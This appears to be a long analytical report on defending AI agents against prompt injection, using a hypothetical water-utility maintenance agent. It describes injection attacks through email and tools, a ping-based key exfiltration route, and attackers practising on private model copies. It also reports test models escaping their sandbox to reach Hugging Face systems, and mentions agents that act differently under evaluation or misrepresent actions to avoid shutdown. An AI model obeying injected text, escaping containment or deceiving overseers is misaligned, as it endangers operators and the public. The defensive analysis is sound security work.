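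The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 family comes from PromptArmor, a security vendor. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modelled on ones seen in practice. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded. If so, the model resisted the attacks in the other known benchmarks but not those in this harder one. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and developers have an interest in reporting few.

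Progress has not been steady, however. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's robustness score on known connector attacks, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means the attack success rate rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding. In a separate audit, Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The audit was not an injection test, but this weakness could matter when an outsider writes in a vendor's name.

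Resistance in one setting also does not transfer reliably to another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. When the same model controlled a computer screen with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. The maintenance agent reads a great deal of outside content, so the utility would be wrong to rely on the lower failure rate.

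### A hundred attempts at 1 percent

Attackers can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 percent and *n* at 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 10 percent with 10 attempts and more than 99 percent with 500. If the developer reduces *p* to 0.1 percent, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10 percent, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to about 63 percent.

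Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose one in ten of an agent's tasks is vulnerable, and each attempt on it succeeds 10 percent of the time, while no attack works on the other nine. The average success rate is still 1 percent. But if an attacker makes 100 attempts on a task picked at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10 percent, because nine times out of ten the task is not vulnerable. Differences between tasks always lower this chance compared with independent attempts at the same average rate, because the probability that all *n* attempts fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, is a convex function of *p*. Its average over several values of *p* is therefore at least its value at their average.

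The results for Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 17.8 percent per attempt would push the cumulative rate past 78 percent on the eighth attempt and very close to 100 percent long before the 200th. VentureBeat reports an actual rate of 78.6 percent after 200 attempts without safeguards, so some test cases evidently resisted every attempt. That resistance offers little protection if the attacker can choose where to attack. In the invented example, someone who knows which task is vulnerable will almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

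Learning by the attacker, by contrast, raises the figure. If the attacker's chance doubles to 2 percent after 50 failures, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 78 percent instead of 63. Much of this learning can happen where the victim cannot see it. Anyone with access to the same model can build a copy of a typical office agent, practise on it, and send the utility only the email that worked. The first attempt the utility receives may then be the attacker's thousandth, with a far better chance of success than the published single-attempt rate. But a utility that notices an early failure can block the sender, and the developer can train the model against the attack. Both responses lower the chance that later attempts succeed.

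An attacker can also send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the expected number of hijacked agents is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the agents run the same model with similar instructions, the email will tend to work on many of them or on none. Water utilities that buy the same maintenance agent from one supplier would therefore risk having many of their agents hijacked at once.

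### Layers, and what an attempt costs

The main objection to relying on the model is that an average rate covers only the attacks tested, while a real attacker can keep trying new ones until one works. Pant and colleagues' argument about overlapping representations is a reason to doubt that training will ever eliminate every such attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI itself said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

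Developers answer that the model is one layer among several. Anthropic uses probes to check what comes into the model and an action classifier to check what goes out, so an attack has to get past both. Suppose, for illustration, that the probes miss 10 percent of attacks, the model follows 5 percent of those, and the classifier misses 10 percent of the resulting actions. Then only 0.05 percent of attacks get through, provided the layers fail independently. But a well-written attack can make them fail together. An email that passes the first check because it reads like ordinary correspondence, as the EchoLeak email did, may also lead to ordinary-looking actions, such as creating a work order, which an action classifier is unlikely to stop.

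Adding safeguards can help a little or a lot. For Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. For Opus 4.8 in the browser, they lowered the rate to 0.5 percent. The lowest rate without safeguards in the same table was 5.9 percent, for Mythos Preview.

A dispute arose in August 2026 over how well Claude Code's layered defences resist injection. Anthropic had hired a firm to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode, and none of the 720 runs succeeded. Cherny wrote that layered defences could reduce success on unseen attacks to approximately zero. If the 720 runs were independent samples of the attacks the product will face, the true success rate would be below about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. wunderwuzzi (2026) then built an attack aimed at this product, described in *Breaking Claude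 Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A routine request to summarise a website led to the attacker's code running in 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. The sample is too small to fix the rate precisely, but it shows that the 0.4 percent limit does not hold for an attacker who studies the target. wunderwuzzi concludes that auto mode is no substitute for isolating and monitoring the agent.

The developers' position is stronger when they argue from the attacker's costs. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the defender detects a failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

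p / ( p + (1 − p) × d )

With *p* at 1 percent and *d* at 10 percent, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 9 percent, even with unlimited attempts. Reducing *p* to 0.1 percent lowers it to about 1 percent. If the defender never detects anything, the attacker eventually succeeds at either value of *p*. A more resistant model therefore helps a utility much more if it investigates failed attacks, as David C advised. Practice on a private copy weakens this defence too, because the utility can't detect those failures.

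When attacks rarely succeed, some attackers will give up or pick an easier target, and that may be enough protection for a reversible action such as drafting a reply. But a low success rate is a weak basis for letting an agent do something that must never happen at an outsider's request. Kim and colleagues, who surveyed 128 papers, argue that defences within single components cannot secure an agent alone, and they combine model-level defences with limits that other software enforces.

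### From office tests to an industrial site

The maintenance agent reads the same kinds of material as the agents in these tests: emails, documents and outside web services. A model that resists injected instructions in a company's inbox will probably resist many of them in a utility's inbox too. But Opus 4.6's results differed between coding and screen control, so a model may not resist them equally well everywhere. The vendor's portal and the work-order system are new settings, and none of the four settings Anthropic used for Fable 5.1 is industrial.

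The utility may also be running a different combination of layers from the one Anthropic tested. Anthropic's injection tests for Fable 5.1 reflect its own products, where a classifier can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. A supplier that builds a maintenance agent on the same model may leave out the probes, add its own filters, or keep an old version in service for years, in which case the utility gets none of the improvement that comes with each release.

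The tests also define a successful attack in terms suited to office systems. Anthropic measures how often an attacker gets the model to follow an injected instruction, and the harms in Gray Swan's benchmark include stolen data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments. Anthropic's measure would not count a false maximum speed on the vendor's portal, because it is not an instruction. An action classifier would need data on the pump's real limits to detect a problem with the setting the agent then proposed.

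The utility could not work out its risk from the attack success rate alone, even if the rate were measured on the right tasks. A two percent rate could mean an occasional leaked email in an office, or an occasional burst pipe in a plant where operators routinely accept the agent's settings. The utility would also need to estimate how many attempts to expect in a year and how many would come from attackers who had practised. A more relevant test would give the agent the utility's own seven tools, feed it false pump data as well as false instructions, and count an attack as successful if a wrong setting reached the operator.

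## The view that existing cyber security practice covers agents

A utility can limit what its agent is able to do even if it does not trust the agent's model to refuse every malicious email. Its IT department has long experience of similar work, such as issuing accounts, withdrawing them when people leave, separating networks and keeping logs. On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advised organisations to secure agents in much the same way. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes their guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, as the five countries' first joint cyber security guidance specifically on agents.

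ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies write that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". They run on software and hardware, work over networks and exchange data with other services, so they face many of the same threats as other IT systems. The agencies therefore want organisations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks, using methods such as access management, layered defences, continuous monitoring and incident response. If a separate team handled AI security, it might test the model thoroughly while nobody reviewed the mail account the model uses. The agencies thus reject the fifth assumption, that testers can judge the model apart from what surrounds it.

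### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical case.

| Category | What it covers | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Access beyond what the task needs, stolen or shared credentials, impersonation of agents | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted outside components, permission checks only at start-up, weak separation between agents, outdated lists of permitted resources | A customer-support agent goes on using a stored permission after an attacker takes over its scheduling component |
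| Behaviour | Harmful shortcuts, misread instructions, deception, unforeseen abilities, manipulation by attackers | An insider asks a patching agent to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Failures that spread through connected agents, tools and data | Agents hand tasks back and forth until resources run short, then accept one another's false outputs |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions, scattered logs, inaccurate answers, actions outside the monitored area | Several agents jointly produce a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

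An IT department would recognise the first two categories, but behaviour is less familiar. It includes agents that, unlike mail servers, act differently when they appear to be under evaluation or misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown. The category also covers harm without an attacker, which the sixth assumption left out.

### The procurement agent

In the procurement case, an organisation lets an agent manage purchase approvals and correspondence with vendors. To avoid delays, staff give it broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files. They review these permissions only when they deploy it. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and stop checking them.

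An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and makes the agent a confused deputy, using carefully worded requests to get contracts changed and payments approved. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate.

Most of the mistakes in this story are old. For decades, administrators have given programs too much access and failed to review it afterwards. But the step from the minor tool to the payments depends on a weakness specific to agents. The agencies warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to an agent. False data from an outside service may corrupt a record in an ordinary purchasing program, but the program's code still determines which function runs next.

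Conventional limits would still have reduced the loss, even if the model did not detect the attack. If the agent had only been allowed to prepare payments for an employee to release, the attacker would also have had to deceive the employee. If it had only been allowed to approve small payments to existing suppliers, the attacker could not have used it to approve any others.

### Identity and credentials

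The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, with keys or a certificate that it shares with no other agent or person. The agent signs its requests with a private key, and the receiving service checks the signature and looks the agent up in a registry. The service should reject any agent or key that the registry does not list. The organisation also periodically compares the registry with the agents that are running, which should reveal forgotten ones.

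NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that people now commonly share their own passwords and accounts with agents, so nobody can tell from the log whether the employee or the agent acted. Other agents use API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. Anyone who finds a key can use it, and developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

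The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends. If the maintenance agent's key to the sensor history is valid for a year and leaks at a random moment, a thief will have six months on average to use it. With a ten-minute credential, the average falls to five minutes. Fisher and Galluzzo also mention a protocol that ties an access token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

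A separate identity makes it possible to take the user's rights into account too. The patching agent deleted the firewall logs because its own permissions allowed it, although the insider had no such right. A service can close that gap by allowing only what falls within all three of these sets:

allowed = agent's rights ∩ user's rights ∩ what the task needs

Suppose a supervisor asks the maintenance agent about pump 3. The agent may read the history of every pump, but the supervisor may see only the histories of pumps at the river station. The agent then receives a credential for pump 3's history, valid for ten minutes. When one agent passes a task to another, the second should get no more authority than the first, and usually less. Fisher and Galluzzo point to an emerging standard called Transaction Tokens that would carry this information from agent to agent.

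These measures do little against the false notice in the pump vendor's name. The sender wants pump 3's readings, which the supervisor is allowed to see and the agent needs for its answer. The sender does not need to steal a credential, because the agent uses its own.

### A check at every call

In the customer-support case, the organisation sets the agent's permissions at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on them. The attacker compromises the scheduling component, reaches account-management functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies propose a central policy decision point, a service that approves or denies each request when it arrives.

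Suppose the pump vendor warns the utility at 10 a.m. that intruders have broken into the vendor's portal, and the utility's security staff withdraw the agent's access. If the agent loaded its permissions at 8 a.m. and nothing checks them again, it will keep querying the portal until it is restarted, whereas a check at every call would block its next query.

The policy service can also examine the details of a request. The utility might allow the maintenance agent to send plant data only to addresses on its list of contractors. The support address in the false notice is not on that list, so the service would block the agent from sending the readings there. It would still allow the work order, because creating work orders is the agent's job, and it would allow a proposed pump speed within the normal range. In each case the service can identify the agent, whom it is acting for, and the requested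 action, but not whose words led to the request, unless another part of the system has kept track of them.

### Tools, networks and stages

An approved list of tools and versions limits what an agent can call. The maintenance agent's list has seven entries. If the vendor adds an ordering function to its portal connector, or rewrites the connector's description, the new version should stay off until someone at the utility reviews it. The description deserves its own review because, the agencies warn, agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

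However, approving a tool does not vet all the text it will later return. The mailbox search would remain on the approved list and would still return the false notice.

Segmentation puts agents in separate network zones, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot move freely to the others. The agencies also want to deny agents write access to logs, which would have protected the firewall logs in the patching example. In a staged deployment, the organisation starts an agent with little access and independence and expands both as its confidence in the agent grows. The utility might begin with the four reading tools, later allow draft work orders, and withdraw a tool if the agent misused it.

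A competent IT department could begin much of this work now. Fisher and Galluzzo write that existing standards already allow narrow, short-lived credentials, though the standards need further development for agents. The overall protection these controls would give is harder to judge, because the agencies provide no measurements of how much any of them reduces successful attacks.

### Low-risk tasks only

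The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This is odd advice for what is fundamentally an IT system. Databases hold payrolls and medical records, and the usual advice is to protect them well rather than keep sensitive data out of them. If existing practice fully covered agents, the restriction would seem unnecessary.

Elsewhere in the guide, the agencies concede that component-level analysis is insufficient because the risks often come from interactions between parts. They recommend safety engineering methods that examine the whole system. They also accept that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

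An employee whose role gives access to every folder on the finance drive will mostly open the few that the job requires, out of habit and for lack of time. An agent with the same role can quickly try many routes to its goal. Fisher and Galluzzo write that even under tight permissions, an agent may exploit a software flaw or pick up forgotten credentials to gain more access.

Something similar happened during an OpenAI test that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described on 24 July. OpenAI was using a benchmark to test the hacking ability of a group of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. To get the solution, the models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software that OpenAI hosted. They reached the internet and then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and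 data. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test is weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do this.

The Directorate concluded that AI-specific measures should complement established security practice rather than replace it. That is reasonable, since the models got out through an ordinary kind of software flaw. But organisations rely on isolation to contain agents whose behaviour they cannot predict, and here the isolated models found the flaw in their own container. Conventional security plans account for attackers who look for such flaws, but they do not usually account for an organisation's own software doing so.

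The agencies can reasonably reply to the charge of inconsistency that restricting an immature product is normal IT practice. A bank would not need a new discipline to decide against running its payments on software it could not yet test properly. The agencies ask organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, and to prefer deployments they can reverse. On this view, organisations can use existing frameworks to decide what an agent may do, and for now those frameworks lead to cautious decisions.

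The reply successfully defends the claim that agents belong inside existing frameworks, but it does not show that existing controls make agents safe for important work. The agencies' restriction suggests that they do not yet believe those controls are enough. Part of the restriction may be permanent. David C, whose agency co-wrote the guide, thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and better standards would not change that for an agent that reads mail from outsiders.

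The guide is also unclear about whether organisations should limit agents to low-risk work or just start there. In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should use agents only for such work. In the conclusion, they advise beginning with it, and the Directorate's July notice repeats only this milder advice. The guide also includes controls that would have little use under a strict limit, such as requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval for high-stakes actions.

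If agents may only ever do low-risk work, the water utility would probably have to withhold the tool that proposes pump settings, and perhaps access to the sensor history if it regards that history as sensitive. If low-risk work is only a starting point, the agent could gain both later. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough.

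### OWASP's list and NIST's open questions

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security flaws, had already published a top ten for agents in December 2025. Its entries mostly name a type of attack or failure, whereas the six agencies group risks mainly by where they arise in a system. OWASP (2025) links several entries to real cases, listing EchoLeak under goal hijacking and an exploit of an MCP connector for the code-hosting service GitHub under supply-chain vulnerabilities.

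Much of the OWASP list overlaps with the agencies' categories. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises one entry as agents reusing, escalating or leaking credentials they have inherited, which falls within the agencies' privilege category. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists "human-agent trust exploitation". For example, an operator might accept a bad pump setting because the maintenance agent proposed it.

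OWASP also proposes a principle of "least agency". As the security company Aikido explains it, an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege means letting the maintenance agent send email only if its work requires it, and least agency applies the same test to letting it decide when to write and to whom. Two agents with identical permissions can differ greatly in how much they decide for themselves. This is rarely an issue with conventional software, because a programmer has already made those decisions.

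NIST treats some of what the agencies recommend as an unsolved problem. The agencies tell organisations to limit an agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires. Three months earlier, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how anyone could establish that minimum when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Some academic researchers see this difficulty as an objection to applying least privilege to agents at all.

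For example, when the supervisor asks the maintenance agent why pump 3 is using more electricity, nobody knows yet whether the agent will need the vendor's portal. If the utility grants access in advance, the agent may hold a permission it never needs. If the agent must request access as it works, a person or a program has to judge each request. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

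Booth and colleagues also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources. They proposed tracking where prompts and data come from, so that access decisions can take this into account. Such tracking goes well beyond checking whether an account may open a file, and it would give the utility's policy service the information it lacked about the false notice. The proposed project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not at first help a utility whose vendor sends its own agent.

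The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's guidance specific to agents remains incomplete. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, but no practice guide so far. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Another project will adapt NIST's main catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. On 20 October, its page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had an outline for predictive systems but no draft for agents.

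Work that builds on established practice has moved faster. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens, which are useful for any software that holds a token. In October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents (Townsend, 2026). They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, the familiar stages of incident response.

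### What organisations do in practice

There is little evidence of how far organisations follow this advice. Fisher and Galluzzo give the fullest account, based on the public comments and conversations with companies. They describe early deployments in which features and quick returns came before security, with shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access. They give no percentages, so their account doesn't show how widespread these habits are.

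The habits persist because they save time. The quickest way to get the maintenance agent running is to give it the department's mail account and a permanent key to the vendor's portal. But the mail system then cannot distinguish the agent from a clerk, so it cannot enforce a rule that applies only to the agent. Fisher and Galluzzo advise organisations to examine their existing access management before adding agents, because agents will make its weaknesses worse.

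## The view that limits must be enforced outside the model

The policy service that the six agencies recommend can identify an agent and the action it requests, but not whose words led to the request. Researchers in systems security, the field that protects operating systems and networks, want software outside the model to track where each request originated and refuse actions prompted by the wrong source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it.

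The approach follows the precedent of operating systems, which run programs without assuming that they are trustworthy. The paper likewise assumes nothing about how well a model resists manipulation. Its proposed checks block a forbidden action whether the model requests it because of an attacker's email, a simple mistake or a goal that the developers never intended. The approach therefore does not rely on the old assumption that harm requires an attacker.

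### The parts that have to work

A system's trusted computing base consists of the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For the maintenance agent, it would include the program that runs the tool calls, the policy, the operating system and any labels on the data. The model would be outside it, along with the mailbox, the vendor's portal and most of the tools. Engineers try to keep the base small because each extra component is another thing an attacker could break.

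The central component is the reference monitor, which compares every requested action with the policy and permits or refuses it. A monitor may give little protection if it misses even one route. Claude Code used to require a person's approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for "ping", which tests a network connection. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file that told the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address it pinged. Looking up that address then sent the keys to the attacker.

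The monitor also has to be predictable. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, explains why a second language model makes a poor monitor. If it refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the other 1 percent, and nobody can prove in advance which requests those are. The classifiers that screen an agent's actions in some current products have this weakness.

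Isolation stops an agent from bypassing the monitor or tampering with it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that even leading governance products run in the same process as the agents they restrict, so the two share one trust boundary. They propose their own operating system as the remedy, but the weakness is real whether or not that system is a good one.

The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems escaped their test environment through a service they were allowed to use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the environment blocked direct internet connections, but a shared service for fetching software packages could make requests on the models' behalf. Models in separate environments also used the service to communicate with one another. Critics conclude from such incidents that a capable enough model will find a way out of any container.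 The paper correctly argues that this container was incomplete, but acknowledges that complete ones are hard to build when they depend on large, general-purpose services. OpenAI's isolation relied on the package service, which is difficult to check thoroughly because of its size.

### Labels that follow the data

The same paper examines eleven real attacks on agents, including one on Microsoft's Copilot. Six involved excessive privileges, but all eleven moved information somewhere it should not have gone. This suggests that controlling access to data is not enough without also controlling where the data goes next. However, the researchers chose the cases themselves and reasoned afterwards about what would have stopped them, so the count does not measure how well any defence works.

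Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts what software may do with data so labelled. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for integrity, which is either trusted or untrusted, and one for confidentiality, which lists the people who may read the data. When software combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

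integrity(x, y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the maintenance department and the operators may read the sensor history, while the maintenance department and a contractor may read the contractor's email. A summary based on both is untrusted because the email is untrusted. Only the maintenance department may read the summary, because only that department may read both sources.

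Two rules then cover most dangerous calls. The monitor permits a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it lets data out only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. The call in the earlier example breaks both rules, because a false notice in the pump vendor's name led the agent to email a month of readings to a support address that was not on the list.

Labelling a language model's output is the hard part. Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of its input influenced an output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once an ordinary agent has read one outside email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the monitor blocks most useful actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

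### CaMeL

To get around this, Simon Willison proposed in 2023 using one language model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the planning model's output as a program in a restricted form of Python.

Suppose the supervisor asks the maintenance agent to send Dana, who schedules repairs, a summary of this week's messages about pump 3. The planning model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but none of the messages. In simplified form, it might write:

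```
messages = search_mailbox("pump 3", days=7)
summary = reading_model("Summarise these", messages)
send_email(to="Dana", body=summary)
```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs these lines. It fetches the emails and stores them under the name "messages" without showing them to the planning model. The reading model has no tools, so it can only return a summary, which the interpreter also stores. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and carries those labels over to anything computed from it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the policy and refuses the call if it would break a rule.

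If the false notice is among the messages, it may fool the reading model, and Dana may receive a summary that recommends a faster pump speed. But the program has no line that fetches sensor readings, creates a work order or proposes a setting, and no email can add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, which means that only trusted input determines which sequences of actions are possible.

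A fixed plan does not protect the values used in those actions. Suppose the supervisor had asked the agent to send last month's readings to the address in the vendor's latest message. The program would then take the recipient from an email, and the false notice could supply the attacker's address. The policy has to prevent this. The interpreter refuses to send the email because the attacker is not a permitted reader of the sensor history.

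### CaMeL's results

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 percent of them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the two injections that were counted as successful in the original tests. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, and the attacker had altered the document. The other was a scoring error, because the benchmark counted an agent as hijacked when it quoted hotel reviews word for word.

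When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs (38 percent), about half as many as with the policies off. That is far below 77 percent, partly because the banking tasks are unusually hard for such a design. Costa and colleagues found that 44 percent of the banking tasks depend on something the agent reads along the way, compared with 5 percent of the office tasks.

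The fixed plan stops many attacks even without policies. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed an action that would not normally appear in the plan for that task. The planning model can still remove this protection. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, the model wrote a program that would carry out whatever actions the file named, and the attacker exploited this.

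Peters-Gill and colleagues more recently tested CaMeL in systems where a lead agent delegates work to specialised agents. They switched off all data policies to measure the fixed plan alone. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. The lead agent pasted text from a web page or database into its instructions to another agent, whose planning model treated it as part of a trusted request. A revised design, multi-CaMeL, passes such text separately from the instructions, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it.

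The same researchers measured the loss in usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. One task is to identify which of a chiller's sensors are relevant to an overheating compressor. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. With Multi-CaMeL, those two models lost less than one further point.

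Most of the failures occurred because the plan was complete before any data came in. Some tasks turned out to need a step that the program did not contain. In others, a specialised agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned similar data instead, which the program treated as correct. At the water utility, the agent could diagnose pump 3 from pump 2's readings even without an attacker.

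CaMeL produced only a small measured gain in security for the strongest models. Without it, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 1.5 percent of the time and never against GPT-5.5. On those figures alone, a utility would give up about 13 points of useful work to remove a minor risk. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result does not mean it would resist an attacker who adapts.

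### FIDES and PRUDENTIA

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is less rigid than CaMeL. It also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but the model can read the text when it cannot continue otherwise, and everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. As a compromise, the planning model can send the reading model a narrow question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and receive only "yes" or "no". An attacker may control the answer but cannot fit an instruction into it.

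Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model, and without the yes-or-no option. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, policy on | FIDES, policy on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

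With the policy on, no genuine attack succeeded against either agent. Without it, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. FIDES usually recovered part of the usefulness lost under the policy. Travel was the exception because the policy allowed many actions there even after the agent had read untrusted text, and because GPT-4o had trouble working with hidden data. The stronger o1 model raised FIDES's travel score to 68 percent.

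*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), later co-written by six of the FIDES researchers, disputes how such results are usually read. The researchers note that companies often require a person to approve each consequential action of an ordinary agent, so they count the tasks an agent completes without asking anyone. Their system, PRUDENTIA, adds to FIDES a planning model that is given the policy and can take it into account. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for an ordinary agent that needed approvals.

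By this measure, information-flow control makes an agent more useful. The argument is persuasive for a utility company that would otherwise have someone approve every work order, but a company that already lets its agent act without approval would notice only the tasks the agent could no longer do.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt a person to endorse untrusted text, which changes the text's label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving each job.

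### A rule for pump settings

Suppose the water utility treats text from outside email as having low integrity and bars the agent from proposing a pump setting derived from it until an engineer confirms the value from another source. The utility labels the supervisor's requests, the sensor history and its own manuals as trusted, and outside email, the vendor's portal and contractors' reports as untrusted. The monitor then permits a proposal only if both the decision to make it and the proposed value are trusted.

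The supervisor asks the agent to find the speed that this week's mail recommends for pump 3 and propose it to the operator. In one case, the mail contains the false notice, which recommends 100 percent. In the other, it contains an honest message from the contractor, which recommends 85 percent until the inspection.

| Step | Refused sequence | Permitted sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter fetches the notice and labels it untrusted | The interpreter fetches the contractor's message and labels it untrusted |
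| 2 | The reading model extracts "100 percent", also untrusted | The reading model extracts "85 percent", also untrusted |
| 3 | The program tries to propose 100 percent | The program asks an engineer to confirm a speed for pump 3 |
| 4 | The monitor finds an untrusted value and refuses | The engineer checks the pump's manual, enters 85 percent and cites the page |
| 5 | The operator receives no proposal | The monitor permits the proposal, and the operator decides |

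The contractor is honest and the notice is false, but the monitor does not detect either fact. It would also have blocked 85 percent without the engineer's confirmation and allowed 100 percent with it. The software can require the engineer to cite a source, but it cannot ensure that anyone reads it.

The engineer confirms one value for one pump, whereas endorsing the contractor's whole email would make every request in it trusted. Garby and colleagues' results show the danger of broad endorsement. They built an agent whose planning model could endorse data, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan had endorsed those contents. At the utility, therefore, only engineers should be able to confirm a setting.

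Labels also have to account for data that affects the program's decisions. Suppose the program starts with a speed of 100 percent and lowers it to 85 if an email reports a fault. An attacker who makes the reading model answer "no fault" has in effect chosen 100 percent, even though that number came from the trusted plan. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss this kind of influence, because CaMeL changes a variable's label when the program assigns it a new value, and here the program skips the assignment. Their system, LLMbda, closes this gap and comes with a machine-checked proof.

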